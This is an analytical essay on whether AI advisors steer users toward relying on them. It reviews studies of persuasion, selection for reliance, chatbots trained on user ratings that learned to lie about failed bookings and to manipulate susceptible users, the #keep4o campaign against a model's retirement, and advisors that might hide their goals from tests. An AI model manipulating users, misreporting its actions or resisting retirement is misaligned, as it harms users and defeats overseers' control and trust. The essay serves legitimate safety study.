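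Persuading only a few decision-makers would produce far fewer suspicious conversations, and a small effect on each person can matter more. Suppose a nine-member board decides by majority, and each member independently has a 40% chance of supporting a proposal to give the advisor direct control of purchasing. The proposal has about a 27% chance of passing. If the advisor raises each member's chance of support to 50%, the proposal's chance of passing also rises to 50%. A 10-point increase per member therefore adds 23 points to the chance that the advisor gains lasting authority. The same increase achieves very little when almost nobody supports the proposal. If each member's chance of support rises from 5% to 15%, the proposal still has less than a 1% chance of passing.

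Much therefore depends on whether an advisor's plans require people to do things they find strange. Mercier's evidence that people resist unfamiliar sources is most convincing for strange requests, but Rushing's politician only had to distrust one aide. I think the account involving a few decision-makers is the more worrying one for an AI advisor. Organisations regularly consider giving software more access to save time, so a request for more access would seem ordinary and some of the board would already be in favour.

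The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was still recent, offers a way to combine the two accounts. It argues that people evolved to resist manipulation by those they don't trust, so a short conversation with an unfamiliar AI should rarely change anything important. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but each has limited time to spend with other people. An AI doesn't have this limit, so it could influence very many people as much as an opinionated partner does, without being more persuasive than a person.

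### Months of advice that is usually right

The same essay describes an assistant that reliably gives correct information about everyday matters its user can check. The user comes to prefer its advice to their friends' advice on matters the user can't check, and lets it choose and summarise their news. The author gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, but called the numbers "very made-up".

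None of the experiments tested an advisor in this position. Participants talked with a stranger, usually for less than 15 minutes, and had no experience of it being right. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. They give this as a reason to doubt that AI would be more persuasive than someone people already know, but it applies equally to an AI that has advised someone for a year.

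In Sabour and colleagues' scenarios about personal problems, participants seemed more likely to switch to a harmful option in later scenarios than in earlier ones. In their scenarios about purchases, participants who trusted AI more seemed to make worse choices. Either result could easily be due to chance, and each participant saw only three scenarios.

Long use may also make people harder to mislead. Someone who has seen an advisor get hundreds of questions right will have seen it get some wrong, and may have learned where it is weak. The driver in Oberman's example stopped checking because the directions were nearly always correct, but a driver who is sent the wrong way once a month will probably keep looking at the map.

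A direct test would give people an advisor for six months and then have it recommend something slightly worse than the best available option, with a modest amount of real money at stake. A comparison group would get the same recommendation from an advisor that was new to them. Researchers could also ask both groups whether they would let the advisor spend a small budget without approval, and check a month later whether the permission was still in place. The difference between the groups would measure how much influence an advisor gains by being right. Repeating the test after one, three and six months would also let researchers estimate how quickly good answers build reliance, which developers need to know before they can use Oberman's model to set a safe session length.

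## Whether today's AI advisors steer their users, and toward what

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. Nobody does this in ordinary use, but an advisor may still steer its users in some direction and may gain something by doing so.

### What would show that an advisor seeks power

Suppose the factory owner has begun to consult the advisor before every decision. An investigator who suspects that the advisor worked towards this would have to show that:

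- The advisor gained influence. Its messages led the owner to do something that extends its reach, such as keeping it in service or giving it access to the company's email.
- It chose those messages for the sake of the influence, because influence serves some further goal. If influence stopped being useful for that goal, the advisor would write something else.
- It does this in different situations and by different means. For example, it argues against its own retirement, asks for more access and discourages the owner from hiring a consultant.

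If flattery has made the owner dependent, the advisor has gained influence, but it may not have sought it. A habit of agreeing with the owner would create the same dependence whether or not the advisor had any use for it. In Oberman's model, the advisor builds reliance only because reliant users give better ratings. A dozen unrelated habits that all increase the advisor's influence would be stronger evidence of power-seeking, because training could easily produce one such habit by accident but probably not all of them.

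### Selecting systems that change their users

A system that could score higher by changing its users may still never learn to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score, *revealed* if the training method would teach the behaviour to a capable enough system, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. The paper shows that a small change in training can reveal a hidden incentive.

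In one test, a simple system plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A system that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers trained the system to maximize only its score in the current round (γ = 0), so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

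They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the copies often learned to cooperate, even though the scoring rule was the same as before. Copies that had cooperated earlier were now collecting the extra points, so selection favoured them.

A company can score each reply separately to stop its advisor from cultivating reliance. This is less effective if the company also tries ten versions of the advisor for a month and keeps the one with the happiest users, because it may select a version that builds reliance.

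Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between games after every round, so that a different copy collected the benefit of each cooperative move. For an advisor, the equivalent would be switching users between versions throughout the trial. Moving the copies removed most of the cooperation in the simple game but did not work well in a simulated news service where showing people a topic increased their interest in it. In that simulation, selecting the best performers made the service predict clicks more accurately and also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the shifting interests into the simulation, so they found only that selection made the shift larger.

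### Training on users' ratings

Users rate chatbot replies for free, which gives companies a cheap source of training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until its ratings stopped improving.

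Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in four settings:

- Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings when the chatbot supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- Others asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.
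- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

In the smoking example, the chatbot had a stake in what the person did next. Williams and colleagues admit this setup is unrealistic because few people would be pleased with such advice so quickly.

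The researchers then repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hide this almost completely. The trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

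Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

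The chatbot learned the second route because repeated training rewarded it. It didn't change its plan during a conversation, though the result may look like a system finding a new route to its goal when people block the old one. The harmful behaviour also often carried over to settings in which the researchers had not trained it, so the chatbot had learned something more general than a few stock replies. But it had learned to get good ratings, and it gained no lasting access or authority. Its conversations were only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and didn't make the behaviour significantly worse.

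Williams and colleagues also let one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This reasoning could be a sign of deliberate manipulation, or it could be an excuse for something the model would have written anyway. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not match how a model reaches its answer.

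### A week of conversations with Claude

Real users are harder to study because researchers can't see what they do after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks:

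- *Distorted beliefs.* A severe case is one where Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- *Distorted value judgements.* In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude.
- *Distorted actions.* In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

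Signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and some of these users then took serious steps such as ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. All of these figures are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but this is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels.

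Claude didn't push these users in a common direction. It told people they were right when they believed they were being followed or believed they were prophets. Users usually asked for this confirmation and built on it, so their claims tended to escalate during the conversation. In one group of conversations with severe reliance, some users avoided other sources of help even though Claude had recommended those sources. These recommendations would have worked against any aim of making users rely on Claude alone.

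Users gave above-average ratings even to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company therefore can't count on low ratings to reveal this kind of harm.

To see how the risks changed over time, Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any model. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase continued gradually for months, and the people who left ratings may have changed.

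The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward replies that take over the user's judgement. A *preference model* predicts which replies people will prefer, and developers use its scores in training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and scored them with a preference model. The highest-scoring replies took over the user's judgement about as often as the replies did overall. If this holds in real training, using the preference model would do little to strengthen or weaken Claude's tendency to take control of people's decisions.

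The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether Claude's influence over one person grows over months. That growth would matter most to an advisor that was cultivating reliance.

### Obedience can look like a wish for influence

If an advisor were trying to make people rely on it, the effect should appear in several kinds of advice. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough check. It gave 25 language models 500 invented requests for each of six behaviours that it treats as helping people stay in control of their lives. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the replies.

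Three of the behaviours would reduce users' reliance on the models. The models averaged 39% for leaving important life decisions to the user, 34% for helping students work out an answer themselves, and 33% for declining to become someone's partner or professional adviser. A typical reply about a life decision expressed some hesitation and then recommended a choice. Anthropic's models averaged about 60% for leaving such decisions to the user, while xAI's averaged 18%.

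A model disposed to make people rely on it should do badly on all three. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 13% for declining relationships, but its 58% for helping students was the second highest of any model. Obedience explains this better than a tendency to seek influence. Doing what the user asks lowers the score in the relationship tests, where the user asks the model to take on the role, and raises it in the student tests, where the students ask for guidance without the answer.

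These habits also seem to depend on developers' choices. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining relationships, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. However, Sturgeon and colleagues tested only replies to a single message, and o3's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings. A model could also do well on every test and still give biased advice to a user it had talked with for a year.

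### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, many people campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o in service. A power-seeking advisor would benefit from such a campaign by its users. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT since May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing. OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

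When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested on social media under #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, or within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January, in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate the model's following, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February, 190 days after GPT-5 had replaced it as the default. OpenAI had said that software developers could still use GPT-4o. However, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that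 four days after the model left ChatGPT, OpenAI also withdrew the developer version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT.

The protest thus kept GPT-4o available to paying customers for about six more months but didn't prevent its second removal. The protesters had several motives. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it, mostly for work, and some did both. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned these private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users.

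Some people at AI companies saw the attachment as a danger. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This warning is reasonable whether or not the model has a goal of staying in service, because a company that can't withdraw a faulty model has lost some control over it.

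Training for approval is enough to explain the campaign. People prefer warm and agreeable replies, so training on their preferences makes a model warmer, and some users grow attached to it and object when the company removes it. This can happen even if the model has no goal of staying in service and doesn't know it is being retired. Lai describes similar grief among users of the companion app Replika when it dropped its erotic role-play in 2023, and of another companion, Soulmate, when it shut down. The social media posts don't show what GPT-4o wrote in private, so finding out whether it had encouraged the campaign would require reading the conversations in which users told it about the retirement.

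The protest may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI wrote that the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If users defend the models they are most attached to, and developers copy those models' style, the traits that cause attachment will spread. This resembles the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, where copies spread because of benefits nobody had trained them to seek. But OpenAI also adjusts its models to reduce emotional reliance, which works against the spread of these traits.

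### A learned goal or a side effect of training

Most of this evidence is also consistent with advisors already seeking influence. Flattery builds trust, so an advisor seeking influence over people with very different views would begin by agreeing with all of them. It might occasionally recommend a therapist because users would become suspicious if they noticed it discouraging outside help. Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to manipulate only the users who are susceptible, without affecting its scores on standard tests. Ordinary conversations might therefore look harmless even if the model had a hidden goal.

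For now, the evidence favours the simpler explanation, that the steering is a side effect of models learning in training to please people and do as they ask. This accounts for the flattery, the differences between users and the uneven scores on HumanAgencyBench without assuming any plan for the future. A hidden goal could also fit these facts, but only if the advisor conceals it whenever necessary.

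Evidence of a different kind could change this. In most conversations, pleasing the user and keeping influence over them require the same reply, so the useful cases are those in which the user would be happiest with an answer that costs the advisor influence:

| What the user writes | Reply from an advisor that has learned to please | Reply from an advisor that has learned to keep its influence |
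|---|---|---|
| They are glad that the company will retire the advisor | It agrees | It gives reasons to keep the advisor |
| They are proud of deciding to manage without AI | It congratulates them | It suggests that they keep checking with it |
| They want to save a rival company's chatbot | It helps as eagerly as it would with a campaign for itself | It is less eager than it would be for itself |
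| They doubt that it should have access to their email | It shares their doubts | It argues for access |

A single result in the right-hand column would not be enough. If a company trains its advisor on subscription renewals, for example, the advisor may learn to discourage people from leaving because those replies raised its score. Researchers could check whether it also argues for email access that has no effect on renewals. They could also tell it that a successor with the same goal will take over tomorrow. An advisor that seeks influence only as a means to its goal should then do much less to resist its own retirement, while one that has only learned to discourage people from leaving should keep discouraging them as before.

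An advisor that recognised these questions as a test could give testers the answer they want and customers a different one. Companies should therefore check their records of real conversations in which users mention cancelling, switching to a rival or granting access. They could do this without anyone reading the conversations by having a model classify them, as Sharma and colleagues did. But the classifier would have to come from a different developer than the advisor, since an advisor with a hidden goal might not report steering by copies of itself.
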